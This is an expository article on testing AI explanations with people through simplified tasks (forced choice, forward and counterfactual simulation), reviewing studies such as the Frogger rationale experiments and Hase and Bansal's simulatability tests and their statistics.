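# Testing AI explanations on people with simplified tasks: preference, prediction, mental models and trust

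## What it means to test an explanation on people

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a model produced its output. An explanation is anything a person sees for that purpose, such as highlighted words in the input, a few similar past cases, a rule, or a sentence in ordinary language. Some explanations, called feature attributions, score how much each part of the input affected the output. Others, called rationales, justify the output roughly as a person would justify a choice, whether or not the justification matches anything the model computed.

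Explanations are for people, so an obvious way to test one is to give it to people and see what they can do with it. Ideally, those people would be the system's eventual users, doing their actual jobs. More often, researchers recruit members of the public, give them a small task that takes a few minutes, and score their answers. The meaning of the score depends heavily on the task, as a toy example can show.

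Suppose a bank's model approves any applicant with income above 40 (in thousands, say) unless the applicant's debt is above 20, and refuses everyone else. An applicant with income 50 and debt 10 comes along, and the model approves her. Two explanations are on offer:

- Explanation A: "Income is above 40."
- Explanation B: "A steady earner is reliable."

A is true but incomplete because it leaves out debt. B is appealing, but it does not describe the model, which has no information about how steady anyone's earnings are.

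People asked which explanation is better may well pick B, because it sounds like a reason and A is only a threshold. But if they have to predict the model's decision on a new applicant with income 45 and debt 5, readers of A will correctly answer "approve", while readers of B will have to guess. If the first applicant's debt then rises to 25, the model refuses her, but readers of A will probably expect another approval because A doesn't mention debt. Readers of B might even do better on this case, because it is common knowledge that lenders dislike debt. So people can prefer B even when A helps them predict better, and A can still mislead them about a case that a loan officer would care about.

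### Three levels of evaluation

Most of the vocabulary for classifying such tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers were largely judging explanations by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed a three-level taxonomy of tests, based on who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

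Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors diagnosing patients. The measure is whether the work improves, for example through more errors caught or less discrimination. For the loan model, loan officers would decide applications with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count studies as application-grounded when experts do a shortened or partial version of their task, and they want researchers to check how much explanations written by humans would have helped.

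Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people who do a simplified version of the real task. The participants can be laypeople, but the experiment should "maintain the essence of the target application".

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. For the loan model, a researcher could treat explanation A as a rule ("approve whenever income is above 40") and count how often the rule agrees with the model. If one applicant in ten has both high income and high debt, the rule agrees 90% of the time, which is a high score, but all its mistakes are on applicants with too much debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or property. They also allow it when a method is immature or when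 experiments on people would be unethical.

The real task gives the strongest evidence, but a simplified one is cheaper to run and easier to control. Trained experts are expensive and hard to recruit, while laypeople cost less and there are far more of them. A researcher who wants to know which explanations people grasp under severe time pressure can also build an abstract task and hold its overall difficulty fixed, which is hard to do in a hospital. The experiment *Describe or Direct?* was a compromise in which final-year medical imaging students solved simplified versions of the staff-rostering problems that an AI system handles in imaging departments. The students knew the clinical routine but had no formal experience of rostering. The design let the researchers try several explanations without building a system for deployment.

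Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which features of the real task a simple one must preserve to keep its essence. Their hypotheses included how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the model's general pattern. In the loan example, explanation A would earn a perfect score if the quiz happened to include no applicants with high debt. If the loan officer's job is mainly to catch bad approvals, that quiz would not test the officer's main task.

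### The three simplified tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave three examples of human-grounded experiments, and a good deal of later work uses one or another of them.

In **binary forced choice**, participants see two explanations and must pick the one they consider higher quality. The result is the share of participants who chose each.

In **forward simulation**, participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. The right answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is wrong. If the model approves an applicant with income 45, a participant who considers that applicant a terrible risk should still answer "approve".

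In **counterfactual simulation**, participants see an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for "related variants", and in one common variant the researcher supplies the change and asks for the new output, as with the debt of 25 above. The two versions can give different results for the same person. A reader of explanation A who is asked how to turn the approval into a refusal can correctly answer "cut her income to 35", but will probably be wrong about what happens when her debt rises to 25.

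The questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) shows how the two prediction tasks look to a participant. The model is a neural network that flags students who are "gaming the system" in an algebra tutoring program, meaning they exploit the software to get through the exercises without learning. Participants see five consecutive student actions as a grid of 24 features, each present or absent, next to the patterns that the network has learned to associate with gaming. For the forward question, they predict whether the model would flag these actions and, if so, which pattern the actions match. For the counterfactual question, they also see the model's label and choose from a list the single change that would flip it, such as adding feature 7 to the second action. They rate their confidence in each answer.

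Pinto and Paquette think forced choice measures whether an explanation fits people's intuitions, but does not truly measure whether they understand it or whether it is accurate. To predict the model correctly, they say, people need an explanation that is both accurate and intelligible, so a good score is evidence of both. That seems right, though a bad score doesn't show which of the two was missing. People can also score well for other reasons. Pinto and Paquette point out that with a simple enough model, people can match patterns correctly without knowing what the model is for. People may also guess well because the model does roughly what any sensible person would do, so a prediction score means little without a comparison group that saw no explanation.

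The term "proxy task" is confusing because researchers use it in two senses. Doshi-Velez and Kim's heading for functionally-grounded evaluation is "No humans, proxy tasks", and some researchers still use the term that way, including Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, used it for tasks in which participants, lay or expert, predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision that the AI is meant to support. They found that results on such tasks did not carry over to real decisions. Their usage has become common, and from here on "proxy task" means a task that people do in place of the real decision. The meaning of "human-grounded" has also changed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any evaluation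 by people, including experts.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

Explanation B is plausible, and explanation A is faithful in what it covers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will tend to produce plausible ones, but they may not describe the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasoning.

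Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people how good it is. If people could tell whether the explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Forward simulation at least partly avoids this problem because researchers compare people's predictions with the model's behaviour instead of asking them to judge the explanation's quality. Jacovi and Goldberg mention it as a way to check whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model.

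People can even prefer the less faithful explanation. Suppose the bank's model had picked up a quirk in its training data and approved people whose application number ended in 7. The faithful explanation would sound absurd and lose almost any forced choice, yet it is the one the bank most needs. Pinto and Paquette argue more generally that a faithful but implausible explanation is a sign of a problem in the model. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, conclude from work with a chess-teaching assistant that most explanations raise user satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

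Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation adequate, as explanation A shows. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) uses the word completeness for whether an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. Explanation A is complete enough for an applicant with no debts but dangerously incomplete for a loan officer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility as a separate quality, defined as whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision.

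An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing, so they will accept right answers more often than wrong ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer.

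Understanding a model means knowing how it behaves, trust is an attitude towards it, and reliance is taking its advice or handing it part of the job. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly note that reliance can indicate trust but does not entail it. For example, a loan officer who is short of time may follow a model that she distrusts. The report also distinguishes the understanding people claim from the understanding they can demonstrate, and recommends measuring both, because people who overestimate how well they understand a system may overuse it.

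### How often researchers test on people

Every recent count finds that papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations on people, although the counts differ a lot. The most quoted figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation by people. They read those, dropped 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 (54%) had run one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

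The figure is best read as a lower bound. The search looked for pairs of words such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", but not "user study", which is probably the most common term. Any paper that tested on people but described the test in other words, or only in the body of the text, counted as having no test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

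Moshkovitz and colleagues used a different method and got a higher number. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the big machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. About 11% claimed a user study, while 56% claimed an experiment on faithfulness. In smaller samples from 2025, the share claiming a user study was about 19% at CVPR (computer vision) and 20% at ACL (language processing). These figures count what the papers claimed, as identified by the language model. Its answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of only 25 spot checks, so the second digit of each percentage is unreliable. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

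Medicine shows how much the field and the definition matter:

| Count | Papers | Share that tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, all fields | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, machine-learning conferences | 617 | about 11% |
| Medical ultrasound | 387 | 2.6% |
| Dental imaging | 61 | 26.2% |

The ultrasound figure is from *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* by Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), who found 10 studies in which experts or readers assessed the explanation. In 72.4% of the studies, an explanation was shown but they found no sign that anyone had evaluated it, though they worked mainly from abstracts and database records. The dental figure, from the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, uses a looser standard because it counts any structured study in which clinicians or other readers assessed cases or model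 outputs.

Testing an explanation on people does not guarantee much by itself. Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' check, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many of the evaluations, researchers did little more than ask participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to a plainly worse alternative with grammatical errors or gaps in its logic.

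## Asking people which explanation is better

In a forced-choice test on the bank's loan model, participants would see an applicant and the model's decision, with the income-threshold and steady-earner explanations side by side, and pick the better one. If 70 out of 100 picked the steady-earner explanation, it would score 70%. The researcher would then calculate how often a split at least that uneven would occur if participants chose at random.

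"Better" is vague, so researchers usually ask a narrower question. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) includes a small preliminary study in which four annotators each chose, from four rationales written by language models, the one that best explained why an answer was plausible (or implausible) and was "also the most believable". An annotator who thinks one rationale explains more and another is easier to believe has no clear way to answer. The wording did suit the study's purpose, which was to find a language model whose rationales would convince people. The annotators also found it hard to choose because the rationales were so similar, and a forced choice counts a weak preference the same as a strong one.

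Side-by-side rating also records how strong the preference is. Participants answer on a scale from a strong preference for one explanation to a strong preference for the other, usually with a midpoint for "no difference", and the researcher tests whether the answers favor one side. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used this design to compare sentences from a language model against highlighted words as explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews. With 0 meaning "about the same", the sentences averaged 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.31 for understandability, both more than one standard deviation above the midpoint. Their advantage was smallest on mental effort. An average near the midpoint can mean that participants have no preference, or that they have strong but opposing preferences.

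Researchers can also show each participant only one kind of explanation and compare the groups' ratings. This is closer to ordinary use, where people rarely see two explanations of the same decision. But people use rating scales differently, so small differences between explanations are harder to detect.

### The Frogger experiments

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog must cross a busy road and then a river, hopping from log to log. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that produces a rationale for each of the frog's moves, and reports two experiments on what people thought of these rationales.

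Ehsan and colleagues first collected over 2,000 examples of people explaining their moves. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for 10 seconds after every move while they explained it aloud. Software transcribed the speech, and the players could correct the transcript. The researchers used these examples to train a small neural network of a kind then common in machine translation. The network turned a coded description of the game (the board, the frog's position, the latest move, the lives left) into a sentence like the ones the players had spoken.

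They trained two explanation generators. The "focused-view" generator received only a 7 by 7 window of squares around the frog. The "complete-view" generator received the whole board, but each square had a 20% chance of holding a dummy value, which discouraged the network from learning coincidences. For the same move to the right, the focused-view generator's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog had to move right to avoid them. The complete-view generator's explanation was that the frog would be more centred and would have more time to react to a car from either side.

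In the first experiment, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing one move with three rationales. One was a random pick from the players' explanations, so it was usually a sensible remark about some other situation. Another was the human explanation that three researchers had unanimously chosen as the best for that move. The third came from a generator: the window version for half the participants, the whole-board version for the other half. Participants rated each rationale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on four statements:

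- **Confidence:** it made them confident in the character's ability to do its task.
- **Human-likeness:** it looked as if a human had made it.
- **Adequate justification:** it adequately justified the action.
- **Understandability:** it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both generators beat the random rationales on all four statements, and the best human explanations beat both generators. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random baseline is low. Beating it shows that the generated sentences fitted the scene, which was an achievement for a small network in 2019, but it doesn't show much about how good the explanations were.

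In the second experiment, the forced choice, a new group of 65 people saw the window and whole-board rationales side by side. They chose which style made them more confident in the agent, and which they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake or done something unexpected but not wrong.

| Question | Window | Whole board | Whole-board share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 | 76% |
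| After a failure | 17 | 46 | 73% |
| After unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 | 71% |

Each row adds up to 63, so two participants are missing from the tallies. Could 48 to 15 be luck? If the 63 people had no preference and picked at random, the expected number for the whole-board style would be 63 × ½ = 31.5, with a standard deviation of √(63 × ½ × ½) ≈ 4.0. The actual count is 16.5 higher, or a little over four standard deviations. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about once in 27,000 tries. Even 45 to 18 would occur only about once in 1,100. (Ehsan and colleagues used a different test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and also found all three preferences significant.)

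Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the preference. With 63 people, the true share who would favour the whole-board style could be from about 64% to 85%. That range accounts only for variation in who took part. Everyone judged rationales for the same five moves, and five other moves might have given a different split. The count also doesn't show what people liked about the style, because the whole-board rationales were more detailed, wider in scope and more concerned with planning ahead.

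The participants' comments help with that last question. They liked detail and foresight, and mostly put up with bad grammar to get it. In one whole-board rationale, the frog waits for a "law", evidently a mistranscription of "log". Many also judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reasons themselves. One person said that knowing the agent's plans would help to "catch mistakes earlier before it makes them", but neither experiment tested whether people could predict what the agent would do.

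### Two limits of the Frogger results

In the first experiment, participants rated the best human explanations lower when they appeared beside whole-board rationales than beside window rationales. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that people were probably rating the three rationales relative to one another. If so, a rating of 4 out of 5 would depend on the other rationales shown, and a researcher could raise it by choosing weaker ones. The comparison is explicit in a forced choice but easy to miss when people give separate ratings on one screen.

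The other limit is that human players, not an artificial agent, chose the frog's moves in the videos. Ehsan and colleagues fed those moves into the generators and showed people the resulting rationales. The ratings can therefore show that people found a rationale a convincing reason for the move, but not that it was faithful to an agent's decision process.

About three-quarters of the participants chose the whole-board style, but with a real agent it might have been the less faithful one. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, explain that a learning agent could play the game well while observing only a 7 by 7 window, the same view that the window generator had. The whole-board generator could mention things that the agent was not considering, and the participants had no way of knowing this.

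### When both explanations are accurate

Preferences are easier to interpret when both explanations come from the program that makes the decisions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent works through a programmer-written tree of goals and possible plans, and software can extract the reasons for an action from this tree.

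A full explanation lists all the relevant reasons. A contrastive explanation answers "why did you do this instead of that?" and gives only the reasons that bear on the difference. Suppose an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer has six parts, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee, that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, and that Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, is out. If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive answer has only two parts, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers using that one.

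Winikoff expected people to prefer the shorter of two versions of an explanation. An online survey drew 161 responses, of which 104 remained after checks for attention and consistency. These participants read six scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. For each scenario, they compared the two explanations side by side on a five-point scale.

| Action | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Preference |
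|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | They are all at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery heads for a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
| Drone hands supplies to a responder | It is there with the supplies, still undelivered | Not significant |
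| Drone flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Not significant |

The full explanation was always "explanation 1" on the scale, but a habit of favouring the first or second option would have pushed all six results the same way. The alternative assumed in each contrastive answer better accounts for the differences between the results. For the pancake, the software compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, but Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had tossing in mind. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake *now* needs to know that the first side was ready, and only the full explanation included that. The charging-station case looks similar, because the contrastive answer left out the low battery. In the last scenario, participants' answers split into two groups, which the average would have hidden.

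Before making these comparisons, each participant had gone through the scenarios with only full explanations, only contrastive ones or none. The full and contrastive groups did not rate the quality of their explanations significantly differently in any scenario, even the four where people later showed a clear preference. People seem to have noticed a difference only once they saw both versions, although groups of about 35 people could also have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

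Trust didn't follow preference either. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive than with full explanations (3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot, 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone). In the spatula and charging-station scenarios, people preferred the full explanation, but those who received it were less sure the system had done the right thing than those who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects long or complicated explanations can lower confidence.

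An older experiment separates the content of an explanation from its wording. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one. It has a rule to bring back everything the person wants and a stronger rule against stealing, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch. When asked why it didn't leave with everything, it answers that doing so would have broken more important rules, and it can then say which ones.

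The 89 participants read five dialogues in one of three versions and rated them on a five-point scale, rather than choosing between explanations. One version used the system's normal English. Another had the same content but left the robot's logical formulas almost raw, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". In the third, the robot gave only a vague answer, such as that the alternative was impossible.

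People who read the normal English agreed more than either other group that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it makes decisions. They also trusted its ability to obey norms more than readers of the raw logic did (p = .004), but the difference from readers of the vague answers was not quite significant (p = .060). Since the raw-logic version had the same content, better wording alone was enough to raise trust. But both alternatives were weak comparisons, and the robot's decisions were the same in all three versions. The ratings of understanding also measure only how well people say they understand the robot.

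### What drives choices between language-model rationales

Modern language models write fluently, so people now rarely reject a rationale for broken grammar. They still seem to prefer rationales that are readable and appear correct and complete. There is less evidence that they simply pick the longer text, and the evidence that they favour reasons they already agree with comes mostly from comments and interviews.

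*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the Frogger studies. Its agents search a simulated building, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. To explain a move, Zhang and colleagues approximated the agent's behaviour with a decision tree (a chain of simple tests, such as whether a room has been explored), took the path that led to the move, and had a language model turn it into prose. Twenty-nine university students compared this prose with three alternatives and rated on a five-point scale which was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action.

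- Against the same decision path written out in a fixed template, participants clearly preferred the prose.
- Against language-model prose based on examples of the agent's past moves, they had no significant preference.
- Against explanations by a human expert, they preferred the expert's.

The template and the prose had the same underlying rules, so the first result looks like a preference for readable writing. But the language model could also infer what the agent was trying to do, so fluency may not be the only reason. In the second comparison, both texts were fluent, and the one based on the agent's decision rules had no detectable advantage, even though its readers were much better at predicting the agent's next move.

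Some participants told interviewers that they knew the example-based explanation did not match the agent's strategy, but they liked it as much or more because it could have been right for an agent with a different strategy. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements and faulty logic, and found no significant relation between the marks and the actual errors. With 29 participants, the study could have missed a weak relation, but it gives no reason to rely on readers to catch made-up details.

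Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) had far more human choices to analyse, but less control, in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. They took existing records of people choosing between two language models' answers, and kept 1,367 mostly mathematical and logical questions from the website Chatbot Arena and 80 from a test set called MT-Bench. Three language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and the three lead researchers scored a sample by hand. Li and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from the scores, and measured how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

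There are eight lists of the five most influential qualities, one for each combination of two data sets and four sources of scores. Correctness is in all eight lists, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and faithfulness in only one. Conciseness is also in five, but it counted against an answer in two of them, so neither long nor short answers had a consistent advantage. Grammar is in none, probably because nearly all the answers were grammatical.

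These are correlations, and the answers came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1, which are now very old. People also saw whole answers to maths and logic problems, where a correct argument usually comes with a correct result. Explanations of an agent's behaviour are rarely that easy to check. The importance of correctness here is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a case like the loan model.

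*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested length more directly. People chose between recommended options whose explanations differed in length, and the difference in word count did not significantly predict whether they chose the more sustainable option (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84). However, the interval includes a moderate effect, and people were choosing an option, not the better explanation.

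*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) gave people language-model explanations of why certain words made a classifier suspect a fake review. Participants examined the explanations carefully and accepted the ones that fitted their own rules of thumb about deception, much as the Frogger participants asked whether they would have given the same reasons. Comparing an explanation with one's own views is a sensible way to judge a reason, but a poor way to check a model that may have picked up patterns no person would think of.

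### From "people prefer it" to "it is a better explanation"

Researchers who treat a win in a preference test as a sign of quality need an argument roughly like this:

1. Participants' choices reflect the explanations themselves, and not the line-up or the wording of the question.
2. People prefer the winner because it gives them a stronger sense of understanding the system.
3. An explanation that gives people this sense also gives them a more accurate picture of the system.
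4. What helps these participants with this task will help the real users with theirs.
5. Therefore the preferred explanation is the better one.

Researchers can strengthen premise 1 considerably by randomising the order, recruiting enough people and using many examples. But the result still applies only to the two explanations compared, and people may prefer a poor explanation because the other is worse.

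The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. Frogger participants often said they wanted to understand the agent, and detail plausibly helped them feel that they understood it. But some of Zhang and colleagues' participants liked explanations they knew were wrong about the agent in front of them.

Premise 3 is the weakest, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people about faithfulness applies directly to it. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could not reliably spot made-up details. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions far more than they raised the accuracy of those predictions.

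Winikoff's pancake example is evidence against premise 4, because the best explanation depended on what the reader wanted to know. Preferences can also reverse when the task changes, so the explanation people prefer in a five-minute survey may not be the one they prefer at work.

Preferences are good evidence of how plausible an explanation seems. The 48 to 15 result, for example, strongly suggests that people found the whole-board rationales more convincing for those five moves. Preference tests can also expose explanations that nobody can follow, such as the shopping robot's raw logic. They are much less useful for telling a true explanation from a false one that reads equally well.

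### Acceptance and ease of communication as goals

In their defence, Ehsan and colleagues say openly that they gave up faithfulness, an accurate account of the agent's decisions, for speed and for language that non-experts can follow. They hope that such explanations will make people feel more rapport with autonomous systems and be more willing to use them. They also point out that people communicate well by giving plausible motives for their actions, without access to the brain processes behind those actions. If the goal is a game character that people enjoy, or a household robot that they don't find baffling, people's reactions are the right thing to measure.

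Zhang and colleagues take a middle position, that an explanation only has to be as faithful as its use requires. For example, people's rough theories about what their pets want are useful without being accurate about animal brains. This is reasonable, but it makes usefulness the standard, which a preference test doesn't measure directly.

Ease of communication matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because an accurate explanation won't inform people who can't understand it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener. A good message lets the listener infer a lot, and length counts against it. So a shorter explanation is better when it serves the listener just as well, but a longer one can be better when it adds something useful. Winikoff's results fit this account. Both of his explanations came from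 the agent's own goals and beliefs, so people choosing between them were mostly judging which reasons were worth mentioning, and listeners are well placed to judge that.

The defence is much weaker when acceptance could do harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people more likely to follow a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Responses to one of the Frogger questions also weaken the defence. When asked what they would want from a robot that had just made a mistake, 46 of 63 people chose the whole-board style. One of them hoped to find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning, which would require the rationale to describe reasoning that the robot had actually done.

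## Asking people to predict what the model will do

Prediction tests score people on how well they predict the model's output, regardless of how much they like the explanation. The usual measure is the simulatability gain, which is people's accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them. If people correctly predict 60% of a bank model's loan decisions before seeing explanations and 68% afterwards, the gain is 8 percentage points.

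The researcher picks inputs, records the model's outputs, shows participants explanations and counts how many outputs they predict correctly. In forward simulation, participants predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how an edit to the input will change the output. If either test is designed carelessly, people can score well without learning anything about the model.

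### How to score well without understanding the model

The simplest forward test shows people an applicant and the explanation of the model's decision on that applicant, then asks them to predict the decision. Many explanations reveal that decision. For example, LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, includes a predicted probability in its explanations. A participant who sees "probability of approval: 0.93" can read the answer there instead of predicting it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) lists three earlier studies that used the same items for the explanations and the test.

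Participants can also predict a model's output without using the explanations, by guessing the true answer. Suppose a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative is right 90% of the time. A participant who ignores the explanations and always answers with the review's true sentiment will match the model on 90% of the reviews. But if the researcher picks the reviews so that the model is right on only half of them, the same strategy scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

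This also works for participants who sometimes misread a review. Let *a* be the share of test items on which the model is right, and *t* the participant's chance of recognising the true label. She matches the model when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are unrelated, her expected score is

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *a*).

With *t* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.9, she scores 86%. With *a* = 0.5, she scores 50% whatever *t* is. (If the reviews that confuse people also tend to confuse the model, guessing the truth will still earn a bit more than 50%.)

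A balanced test doesn't estimate how well people would predict the model in ordinary use. If the model is 90% accurate, someone who always guesses the true answer would predict 90% of its outputs in ordinary use. That is better overall than someone who predicts 70% of its correct outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. But only the second person would anticipate any of the model's errors, which is often what an explanation is meant to help people do.

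Not all recent studies balance their items. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 beer reviews and 20 news items on which every model it compared was 80% to 90% accurate. Participants classified the texts once without explanations, which gives a baseline. But anyone who could tell the true label would have scored 80% to 90% in that round, so explanations had little room to improve the score.

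### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal designed their tests around four controls, which they say no earlier study had combined:

- They kept explained items separate from test items, so the explanations could not give away the answers.
- They measured people's accuracy after seeing the same examples without explanations, because examples alone can teach people a lot about a model.
- They balanced the test items by whether the model was right.
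- They required a prediction on every input. If people can skip items, a rule like "approve anyone with income above 200" might earn a near-perfect score on the few applicants it covers.

They tested 32 trained undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One task used short excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative with 81% accuracy. The other used tabular data (records with a fixed set of fields). A network predicted from a person's census record whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy. Because both networks were usually right, participants could have predicted most outputs by guessing the correct answer if the test had not balanced the networks' correct and incorrect outputs.

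The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw 16 or 32 inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions. Next to each input was an edited version, and participants predicted the model's output for it. They then repeated the task with an explanation of each original prediction. Software made the edits by changing one to three fields of a census record or by swapping a few words of a review for similar ones. Half the edits changed the model's prediction, so someone who always answered "no change" would score 50%.

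Each participant worked with one of five explanation methods:

- LIME lists the five features that matter most in its weighted sum, with their weights.
- Anchor finds a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model's prediction will very probably stay the same.
- The prototype method classifies an input by its similarity to typical examples and shows the most similar one.
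- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that lead from the input to one with the opposite prediction.
- The composite method combines explanations from the other four.

Ten participants took the test a second time with a different method and a different kind of data. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 of them forward and 1,063 counterfactual.

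### Two significant gains out of twenty

Before seeing any explanations, participants averaged 63% accuracy on text and 71% on tabular data, well above 50%, using only unexplained examples and their own common sense. The table shows the change in accuracy once they had explanations, in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% interval. The first two columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

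| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

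Only the two gains in bold are significant at the 5% level: LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and prototypes in counterfactual tests (p = .032). LIME's gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, and the gain from prototypes anywhere from about 1 to 18.

The table has 20 comparisons, and Hase and Bansal report no correction for making that many. If the explanations did nothing and the 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the chance of two or more would be about 26%. These comparisons overlap, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. It gives .28 for LIME and .64 for prototypes, so neither gain is statistically significant after correction. Bonferroni is strict when tests overlap, but even if each column is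 treated as a separate family of five comparisons, the corrected values are .07 and .16, still above .05.

The intervals for the other 18 results are just as wide, so those results don't show that the explanations were useless. Anchor's gain on text, for example, could be as high as 11 points. The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and data, or only about four tests per combination, so a few unusually quick or confused students could have moved any of these numbers.

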